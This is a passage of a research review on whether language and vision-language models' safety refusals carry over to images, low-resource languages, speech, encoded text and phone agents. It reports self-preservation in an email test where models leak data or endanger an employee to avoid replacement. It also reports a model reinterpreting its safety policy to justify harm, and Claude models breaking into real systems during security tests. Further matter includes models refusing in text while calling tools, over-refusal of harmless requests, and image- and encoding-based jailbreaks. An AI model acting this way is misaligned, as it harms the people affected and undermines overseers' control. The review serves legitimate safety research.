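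*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model's refusals can fail to extend to images it understands. In the paper's training recipe, developers first train only the projector, on 558,000 images, and then the whole model, on 665,000 images with instructions and answers. The loss depends only on the text that the model produces, so the activations for a picture of a knife don't have to resemble those for the word "knife" as long as the answer is right. If the refusal mechanism responds only to the kind of activations that text produces, a model could describe the picture accurately without triggering it.

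To measure the gap, Xu and colleagues collected 20,531 images of weapons, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. The table gives the share of inputs for which the model avoided a harmful answer, as judged by another model:

| Model | Guns, caption | Guns, image | Pornography, caption | Pornography, image |
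|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 51.9% | 2.0% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.3% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.9% | 5.7% | 70.6% | 4.2% |

On captions, each model scored less than three points away from the language model it was built from, so adding vision had not damaged its safety on text. Very little of that safety carried over to images.

However, the test has no harmless images, and some of the harmful ones are mild. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer on 83% of the captions about cigarettes, which looks more like sensitivity to a word than good judgement. Part of the gap between captions and images may exist because only the captions contain such words.

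### Repairing the gap from text

Xu and colleagues located the layers at which a model starts to favour words of apology when it reads harmful text. Adding a caption's average activation to the image tokens made the models much safer on images, especially when it was added at those layers. So the refusal mechanism still works if it gets the right input. But the caption's activation also adds information that something harmful is present, so the experiment can't show that the model had already recognised the harm in the image.

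Their repair changes the training instead. It gives the model each image along with a related text from a search system, and adds a loss at every layer:

loss = −cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

I, C and R are the average activations for the image, its caption and the retrieved text. The first term pulls the image towards its caption, and the second penalises the model if the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is. If cos(R, C) is 0.6, raising cos(I, C) from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.40 to −0.20.

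With Mistral-7B as the language model, the trained model avoided harmful answers on 30.8% of the gun images and 20.7% of the pornographic ones, and it did about as well as similar models on ordinary vision tasks. Across the seven categories, its rates were 53% to 77% of Mistral-7B's rates on captions. This was a large improvement without any safety training on images, but the model still gave harmful answers to most of the images. The search system's database also included 5,000 harmful texts, so some of the caution may come from the retrieved text. Without that text, the model was still safer than an ordinary LLaVA model, but by a smaller margin.

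### Images can move activations either way

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tested how well the activations of vision-language models (VLMs) distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They paired each image-and-text request with a version in which a caption replaced the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a linear classifier trained on the activations was about 90% accurate for the caption versions and 65% for the image versions. A classifier trained on the caption versions labelled about 70% of the harmful image versions as safe. The images shifted the activations towards the harmless side, and the shift was much larger for requests that the model answered than for those it refused.

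Their repair uses a direction s, which runs from the average harmful caption request to the average harmless one:

x′ = x_image − (the part of x_image − x_caption that lies along s)

Suppose the caption version of a request extends 1 unit along s and the image version extends 5. The repair subtracts 4 units from the image version, so the two match along s, and leaves everything else about the image unchanged. In effect, the model processes the image, but its harm score comes from the caption. If the caption leaves out the harmful detail, the repair can't restore it.

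The form of the image mattered a great deal. These are average rates of non-refusal for five models on MM-SafetyBench, a test of 13 kinds of risky request:

| Form of the request | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 46.6% | – |
| With a generated picture of the subject | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| With the key content written inside an image | 69.0% | 40.4% |

Text inside images made the models much less likely to refuse, while pictures of the subject made almost no difference. Zou and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of these responses may have been useless. Their fix rarely made the models treat ordinary images as unsafe, but they didn't test harmless images that look alarming.

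The 65% figure matters for the competence hypothesis because a classifier trained on image requests would still find a clear harm signal if the image only shifted it. These two older models apparently recognised harm in images poorly, and the caption partly made up for this.

D'Incà and colleagues found a different problem in three newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B. Steering with a refusal direction computed from text made the models refuse harmful images more often than safe ones at most layers. But safe images also moved activations far towards refusal, most clearly in Gemma, and steering at one of Gemma's layers made it refuse 96.4% of them.

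To correct for this, they measure what all images have in common by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images. They subtract that average from each new activation and push the model towards refusal only if the result is positive along the refusal direction. Suppose the coloured images average 5 along it, a safe photograph scores 4 and a harmful one 7. Both photographs would be pushed towards refusal without the subtraction, but subtracting 5 leaves −1 and 2, so only the harmful one is. The harm signal was easier to separate after this correction in all three models, which suggests that a larger signal for "this is an image" had been hiding it. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that directions from harmful text increased the tendency of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B to refuse risky image requests they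 had previously answered, and affected harmless requests less.

### A change in caution without a change in judgement

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, help to explain why the two studies found shifts in opposite directions. They sent 17 open models 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, with and without an empty image. Some models have a reasoning mode that can be on or off, which made 22 settings in all. They described the results with two quantities from signal detection theory:

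- separation: d′ = z(H) − z(B)
- threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(B)]

H and B are the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, and z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero and 84% at about 1. A higher c means that the model refuses less overall. For one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
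| Text only | 61.8% | 20.9% | 40.9 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| With an empty image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 24.5 | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The model separated the two kinds of request equally well in both cases, but its threshold rose. Refusal selectivity still fell by 16 points, so a fall in selectivity doesn't always mean worse judgement.

The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, towards more refusals in 10 and fewer in 7. In a differently trained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it moved in the opposite direction from the version in the table. Separation showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as empty images, but neutral text of the same length usually didn't.

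Poor understanding of the request can't explain this. In most settings the image came after the request, and these models process tokens from left to right, so the activations for the request itself were identical with and without the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the image's average effect on the last input token to text-only requests raised refusals of harmless requests from 44 to 65 out of 100. A random change of the same size had no clear effect.

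Some reasoning models give harmful answers more often when a request is written inside an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three of them the same harmful requests as text and as images, each time with a written reminder to be safe. From text to images, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision and from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

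### Language and images together

Large commercial models show a less consistent pattern. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tested four of them on 363 harmful scenarios, each with and without an image, in American English and Mexican Spanish. Human translators prepared the Spanish versions, and nine native speakers per language rated the answers from 1 (not harmful) to 5. The table gives the share of ratings above 1:

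| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Images made little difference on average (24.4% with them and 26.0% without), and Pixtral was safer with them. Language mattered more, but its effect varied by model. Pixtral was the least safe model in English, but Qwen Omni was the least safe in Spanish, mainly because Pixtral was much safer in Spanish than in English. All four models presumably read Spanish well, so competence probably doesn't explain these differences.

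Ford and colleagues also report that prompts relying on persuasive wording worked less well in Spanish than in English, while those built around a harmful image worked better. They conclude that safety training is tuned to English rhetoric and that images bypass it in a different way. They had no access to the models' activations or training data, so this explanation is a guess. Different people rated the English and Spanish responses, which could affect the overall difference, but uniformly more lenient Spanish raters would not easily explain why the models ranked differently in the two languages. The study included no harmless requests, so Pixtral may simply refuse more requests of every kind in Spanish.

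### Speech and accents

*SARSteer* (2025) cites early findings that audio models were far more likely to comply with harmful speech than with harmful text. The gap seems to have narrowed for plainly worded requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that leading models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found only small differences in toxicity between answers to audio and answers to text. Phi-4's answers were slightly more toxic for audio, and Qwen2's were slightly more toxic for text.

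The models did worse when the risk was audible but not stated in words, for example when it depended on who was speaking or what was happening in the background. Leading models could usually identify the cue when asked about it and responded well when the prompt stated it in words, but they often ignored it when they could only hear it. *VoxSafeBench* calls this the "speech grounding gap". Because the study tested perception separately, this gap is some of the clearest evidence in any domain that a model can understand a risk without acting on it. In other cases, the models missed the cue or didn't know the right response.

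Accents can make a model look safer than it is. *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models in several languages, found that non-native speech increased the number of harmless but unrelated answers, most of all in GPT-Realtime2. This is probably because the model understood the speakers less well. Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer in text. Nawal and colleagues examined 200 non-harmful answers that small models gave in Chinese and Hindi. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% were unusable or declined because of the language. *RedVox* didn't test harmless requests, so it can't show whether people with foreign accents also get more unnecessary refusals.

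Refusal in audio models seems to depend on the language model they were built from. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) removed a direction separating harmful from harmless inputs at different points in the model. Removing it where the audio enters had little effect, but removing it in the middle-to-late layers of the language model made a refusal less likely. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction computed from the language model alone also worked in the full audio model. The study measured only the first token of the answer, so it doesn't show how the rest of a refusal is produced.

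A model's activations for speech and text can also be similar and still lead to different answers. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) found that in deeper layers the two sets of activations became more similar in direction but less similar in size. The more similar the activations were, the smaller the gap in ordinary ability. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) adds that similarity doesn't guarantee the same answer, and traces part of the problem to the late layers where the answer forms. Neither study tested refusals, but a refusal that depends on those late layers could fail in the same way.

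### A guard built on shared layers

A developer can also leave the model's refusals alone and read the harm from its activations. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built a guard on the idea that models represent similar meanings alike across languages and media, as in the semantic hub. They choose the layer where this is most true, using a score:

U-Score = average similarity of matching pairs − average similarity of non-matching pairs

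A matching pair is a sentence and its translation, an image and its caption, or a recording and its transcript. The measure is again cosine similarity, corrected for unrelated pairs as in Wu et al. The best layers were layer 57 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B for text, layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B for images, and layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni-8B for speech.

A small classifier then learns to label the activations at that layer as harmful or harmless. For text, the training data came from 2,800 English examples, translated into other languages and converted into encodings. Verma and colleagues trained on half of the 73 languages and encodings and tested on all of them. The last row of the table is a calculation, not a result from the study:

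| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
| AegisGuard, strict version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| A guard that flags everything | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The last row shows why these accuracies should be interpreted carefully. Five of the seven test sets appear to contain only harmful prompts, and the other two are about half harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score about 86%. The strict AegisGuard's high score on encoded text may therefore mean that it flags almost anything it can't read. OMNIGUARD can generally tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, since it scored 75% to 77% on the two mixed sets, where guessing would score about 50%. But there are no separate results for encoded text on those sets, so it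 isn't clear how well OMNIGUARD judges encoded prompts.

The choice of layer is better supported. On four datasets that also include harmless texts, the layer with the highest U-Score averaged 73.4% accuracy, compared with 59.1% to 68.3% for three other layers. This suggests that shared representations help a harm classifier transfer.

Another guard, also called *OmniGuard* (2025), reasons about an input before judging it. It generally transferred well to kinds of input missing from its training. On audio, it did no better on kinds it had seen (an F1 of 64.6%) than on kinds it hadn't (65.1%).

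### Code and encoded text

A model must be able to read an encoding before its safety there can fail dangerously. Otherwise it will usually produce nonsense. Suppose an older model can read 5% of the requests in some encoding and refuses none of them. It can give useful answers to at most 5%. If a newer model reads 90% and refuses half of those, it can usefully answer up to 45%, nine times the earlier limit, even though it refuses more often. If it refused 95% of what it could read, as it might in plain English, only 4.5% would get through. Growing ability therefore creates a safety gap only if refusal fails to keep up with it, a failure that mismatched generalization predicts and the strong competence hypothesis rules out.

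The results from Verma and colleagues fit the first part of this account. The U-Score was much lower for encoded text than for natural languages, which suggests that Llama-3.3-70B understood little of it. The image guard detected at least 98.8% of harmful prompts in four kinds of altered writing but only 0.4% when the image contained encoded text. A guard that relies on a model's own activations misses harmful requests that the model doesn't understand. Those misses are less worrying, but the guard may also miss requests that the model understands only in later layers.

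They also compared the model's accuracy at detecting harm with its accuracy at an ordinary task, telling positive sentences from negative ones, in each language and encoding. The two generally rose together, as the competence hypothesis would predict. But harm detection was sometimes fairly accurate where the ordinary task was near chance. In those cases the model may have recognized harm, or it may just have tended to flag unfamiliar text.

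By contrast, a version of the guard trained only on English was right about half the time on prompts presented as program code, no better than guessing. Training on fewer than five code examples raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. So few examples can't have taught the model to read code, so the distinction the guard used must already have been in the model's activations. However, the guard may have learned to tell instructions from comments, because the harmful prompts came from a collection of instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments.

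Safety training can also fail on code-like output. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models that could call software tools, and found cases in which a model refused a request in text while calling a tool to carry it out. With a system prompt that stressed safety, this happened in 1.0% of text refusals for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek. A model that refuses a request has usually understood it, so poor comprehension is an unlikely cause.

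### Is the obstacle understanding or refusal?

Images and low-resource languages affect refusals differently. In signal detection terms, the refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B give a separation between harmful and harmless requests of about 3.9 in English but only about 1.0 in Sinhala, so the model was much worse at telling them apart in Sinhala. Adding an empty image often changes only how readily a model refuses, and in many models it makes refusals more common. A lack of competence would also reduce separation.

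When the harmful content is in the image itself, both problems can occur. The two older models that Zou and colleagues studied separated harmful from harmless image requests poorly, much as small models do in Amharic. Newer models look more like small models in Swahili or Hindi, which have a harm signal but don't reliably refuse.

The kind of task can affect how a model represents a harmful request, even when the image stays the same. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared harmful questions about an image with harmful requests to point to something in it. The pointing requests produced activations closer to those for harmless requests. In VisionReasoner-7B, training on refusals moved the activations for harmful pointing requests from 0.08 to 0.49 along a refusal axis, while those for harmless pointing requests moved only from 0.04 to 0.11. The model could therefore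 learn to treat harmful and harmless pointing requests differently, though some of the change may have come from better recognition of harm.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that three kinds of audio model stopped refusing harmful content after training on harmless recordings, even though they kept the competence to detect it. Their audio encoders were frozen, so the training hadn't changed how they processed sound.

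## What this implies for unfamiliar situations in general

A situation can differ from training in more ways than language or medium. Models now also work as agents, carrying out tasks with software instead of only answering questions, and agents meet situations that no safety training example described. Two well-known general arguments reach opposite conclusions about whether alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend, carries over to such situations.

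### Two opposite predictions

Soares (2022) argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares expects AI systems at some point to become very good at fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them, a jump the essay calls a "sharp left turn". Many kinds of training teach accurate thinking and good planning, because these help with almost every task. Soares compares this general skill to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But the skill can serve any goal, and there is no similar well for the goals developers want. Skill may even undo earlier safety training. For example, staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so a system that plans well may abandon a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

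The main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped them reproduce. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they didn't adopt reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing. This is a single example, and Soares concedes that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their training.

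A more recent essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, adds a mechanism. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with a 2. It will probably find the mistake, because its code fails or its calculations contradict each other. If it has instead learned to make people psychologically dependent on it, it gets no evidence from the outside world that this is wrong.

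*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues the opposite, mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models are often a small addition to a language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what judging requires. A model that judges outcomes can also treat any it is unsure about as bad, while an agent that is unsure how to reach a goal still has to find a way. And people write about values constantly, so a model learns them mostly from ordinary text, with little extra training.

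Millidge cautions that a model trained hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors, and that it isn't clear how to make a system act on the values it understands.

### What the evidence on languages can test

The self-correction argument fits mismatched generalization well. Almost any Yoruba text in pretraining helps correct a model that misreads Yoruba, but only safety examples correct a model that fails to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba, and developers may not include any.

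If Millidge is right, a model should learn to judge harmful requests in a language no later than it learns to answer them. Some results fit this prediction. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, for example, labelled African-language prompts well but handled them much less safely. The reward model that scored near chance in low-resource languages isn't a clear counterexample, because the chat model in the same experiment gave mostly irrelevant answers in those languages. The point about caution has less support. Qwen2.5-7B could barely tell harmful from harmless requests in either Yoruba or Amharic, yet it often refused in Yoruba and hardly ever in Amharic, so a model can err on the side of caution when it is unsure but doesn't do so automatically.

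The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Millidge writes mostly about what a system can judge and Soares about what it pursues. Both arguments are compatible with a model that detects harm too weakly to refuse, or that detects it and answers anyway. Soares says that a language model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way.

The narrowing of language gaps in newer models barely tests Soares's argument. Refusing a request in Swahili doesn't obviously conflict with any goal the model is pursuing, so better planning wouldn't lead it to stop refusing. The language experiments also didn't involve a sudden jump in general ability. Soares expected alignment test scores to improve before such a jump and said in advance that the improvement would not be reassuring, though he admitted that this is an inconvenient property for a theory.

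The language results are also an easy test of Millidge's view, because they mostly concern theft, weapons, fraud and other harms that people have written about for centuries. A model has plenty of text about these harms to learn from, but it may not have plenty about harms that only AI agents can cause.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of both arguments, traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes the model has. A chatbot whose developer tests its answers is closer to the situation Millidge describes, and an agent that works alone for days is closer to the one Soares fears.

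### Reasoning about written rules

One way to make safety training carry over to unfamiliar situations is to teach a model the rules themselves and have it apply them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early version, used for its o1 model. The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They show it a request and the relevant safety policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer. They then delete the policy from these examples and train the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers rated highly by a judge model that can see the policy.

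In OpenAI's main example, o1 receives an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. It decodes the request in its reasoning, finds the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. If this worked every time, the model could compare any request it could restate in plain words with its rules, so its safety would extend as far as its competence by design.

OpenAI reports strong generalization to situations outside the safety data, but its announcement gives no figures for languages or encodings missing from that data. It compares o1 only with OpenAI's older GPT-4o and other companies' models, so better general reasoning could account for some of o1's lead.

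Al Sahili's small experiment is a partial check, because its safety data was designed around the same kind of deliberate reasoning. English examples alone made the model safer on average across five languages, which suggests that the reasoning carried over to some extent, but translating the requests made the model safer still.

Mowshowitz describes a more basic limit of written rules in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He argues that the method helps a model with good aims avoid mistakes within a written framework, but would only help a model with bad aims pursue those aims. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, share some of this worry. They see o1 as a hopeful sign that alignment is progressing alongside capabilities, but warn that the trend may not last because more advanced models could develop goals of their own.

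### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

Examples of good behaviour don't show why the behaviour is good, so a model can draw the wrong lesson from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on synthetic documents that attributed the preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of America. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The examples were identical, so the explanations must have determined how the models generalized.

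The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. Their test put a model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might be replaced and had a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The training examples were ordinary single-turn conversations. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
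| None of the following | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The second row copies only the first stage of deliberative alignment, without its reinforcement learning. With far more examples, this method caught up on Qwen3-32B, so the documents may mainly reduce the amount of data needed for that model. Although the situation was new to the models, the documents had discussed self-preservation at length, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The result is therefore good evidence that a principle can carry over from conversations to agentic tasks, but weaker evidence about dangers the principles don't mention.

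Explanations also made models less likely to misuse their rules. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Both additions lowered the overall rate of harmful behaviour.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a broader form of generalization. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate alignment tests than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty improvements and three declines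 were statistically significant. In the cleanest version of the experiment, these conversations were all about health, yet the model still became less deceptive and less likely to cheat on coding tasks.

This supports Millidge's side, since good behaviour spread well beyond the subject of the training. But the same study found that alignment is far from a single trait. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11. That is more than chance, but a good score on one test is a poor predictor of a good score on another. Earlier research, which Jagadeesh and colleagues cite as their motivation, also found that training on narrow misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make a model worse in unrelated areas. Broad generalization can therefore spread the effects of a developer's mistakes too.

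### Safe or merely unable

Agents raise the same problem of interpretation as low-resource languages, because an agent that can't find the right button does no harm. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 moments from real phone sessions in more than 130 apps where the next tap mattered. In one, a user has asked for a song and the screen demands a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, the unsafe one is to subscribe, and tapping somewhere irrelevant is neither. These are the results for six of the eight agents, on the 684 cases that a program could score:

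| Agent | Score on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
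| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

Claude took the safe action three times as often as AutoGLM, which usually did nothing relevant, but a test that counted only unsafe actions would rate AutoGLM almost as highly. Similarly, in a smaller test, taking away the screenshots cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 13.0% to 4.1%, because agents that couldn't see the screen failed to do anything relevant 77.0% of the time.

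Tang and colleagues conclude that general skill doesn't reliably predict safe choices. Across the eight agents, skill on ordinary tasks correlated 0.91 with how often they did something relevant, but only 0.24 with how often they chose safely when they did. With so few agents, the second correlation is very uncertain. Its true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and leaving out AutoGLM raises the estimate to 0.71. AutoGLM's share of safe choices is also based on the fewer than 200 cases in which it did something relevant, and those may have been the easier ones.

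A comparison of Claude and MobileAgent supports the conclusion better. Their scores on ordinary tasks are nearly equal (although Claude's allows for less accurate taps), but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions were safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's. MobileAgent could often choose safely between options, since 80.0% of its relevant actions were safe in 102 cases that required a choice between two clearly separate buttons. But when the user's instruction was itself harmful, MobileAgent and two other specialised phone agents took the safe action at most 5.2% of the time and carried on in more than two thirds of cases. Because these agents could operate the phone, their failure to stop looks more like a gap in safety training than a lack of competence.

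The same ambiguity affects judgements about the most capable models. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

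Low risk of that kind lasts only as long as the limits do. In November, METR had much more access to internal data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk, this time from models that automate AI research, had been low in July. But the review found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly with scale, which is close to what Soares predicts.

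### Where the comparison with translation breaks down

Translated requests are an unusually convenient test of generalization. A request to falsely accuse a colleague means the same thing in English and Yoruba, and we know the right response to both versions. Pretraining has also partly linked the two languages inside the model, so the model has a way to relate the unfamiliar version to the familiar one.

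A new kind of action may have none of these advantages. Suppose an agent sets prices for several competing shops and discovers that it can raise all their profits by spacing out their discounts. Nobody asked it to do anything harmful, and no earlier case is quite the same. Lawyers might disagree about whether this is illegal collusion. Researchers couldn't calculate refusal selectivity for such cases until somebody decided which ones were harmful.

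Even on phones, the right answer depends on a rule about what an agent may do without asking. When Tang and colleagues applied a more permissive rule to the same recorded actions, some were reclassified between safe and unsafe. Adding that rule to the agents' instructions also changed their behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. Claude failed to do anything relevant in 51.5% of cases, up from 38.0%, while GPT-5.5's rate fell slightly.

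Small models fail in Amharic partly because they understand little of it, a handicap that an agent working in English doesn't have. Failures in low-resource languages therefore don't imply worse failures elsewhere, and they may overstate the danger in new situations that a model understands well. Good results in Bengali, though, provide little evidence about situations where nobody has settled what the model should do.

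A model can understand a situation and still act badly in it, and this is the finding most likely to apply more widely. It has appeared in low-resource languages, in speech, and in models that refuse a request in words while calling a tool to carry it out. *Mapping the space of LLM values*, a research note, describes a similar problem in agents. Developers often train models to hold back in a chat when they aren't sure that a response is safe, but the same models may take risky actions as agents, such as permanently deleting emails.

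### When skill outruns the recognition of harm

An agent is most dangerous when it can complete a harmful task but doesn't recognise the harm. An agent that lacks the skill will usually fail, and one that recognises the harm at least has a signal that training or steering can strengthen.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models were skilled enough to break in, but the harm depended on the systems being real, which contradicted what the models had been told. By contrast, the harm in a translated request is usually visible in its wording.

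Anthropic found these cases only afterwards. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of them. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

A developer would have to measure skill and recognition separately on the same tasks to detect the combination before deployment. The phone results suggest that if AutoGLM learned to do something relevant in every case but chose no better than it does now, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to about 33%. Claude's would rise only from 7.9% to 12%. This projection assumes that the cases an agent can't yet handle would divide between safe and unsafe actions in the same way as the ones it can. That assumption may be wrong, but a developer could at least see from the projection that AutoGLM's low rate depends on its incompetence.

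Developers could repeat this measurement on each new version of a model and look for tasks where its skill has risen faster than the rate at which it chooses safely. As with languages, they would need harmless tasks for comparison, in this case ones that require the same skill as the harmful tasks. They should also ask the model, separately from the task, what its action would lead to and whether that would be harmful. If it answers correctly but acts unsafely, it probably needs training to act on what it knows. If it doesn't foresee the harm, more examples of refusal may not help much, and it may need to learn more about the domain first.

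These checks depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. The checks also cover only the harms that somebody thought to include. For other harms, a developer can limit which irreversible actions an agent may take without a person's approval, but that person may well approve a harmful action if they don't foresee the harm either.
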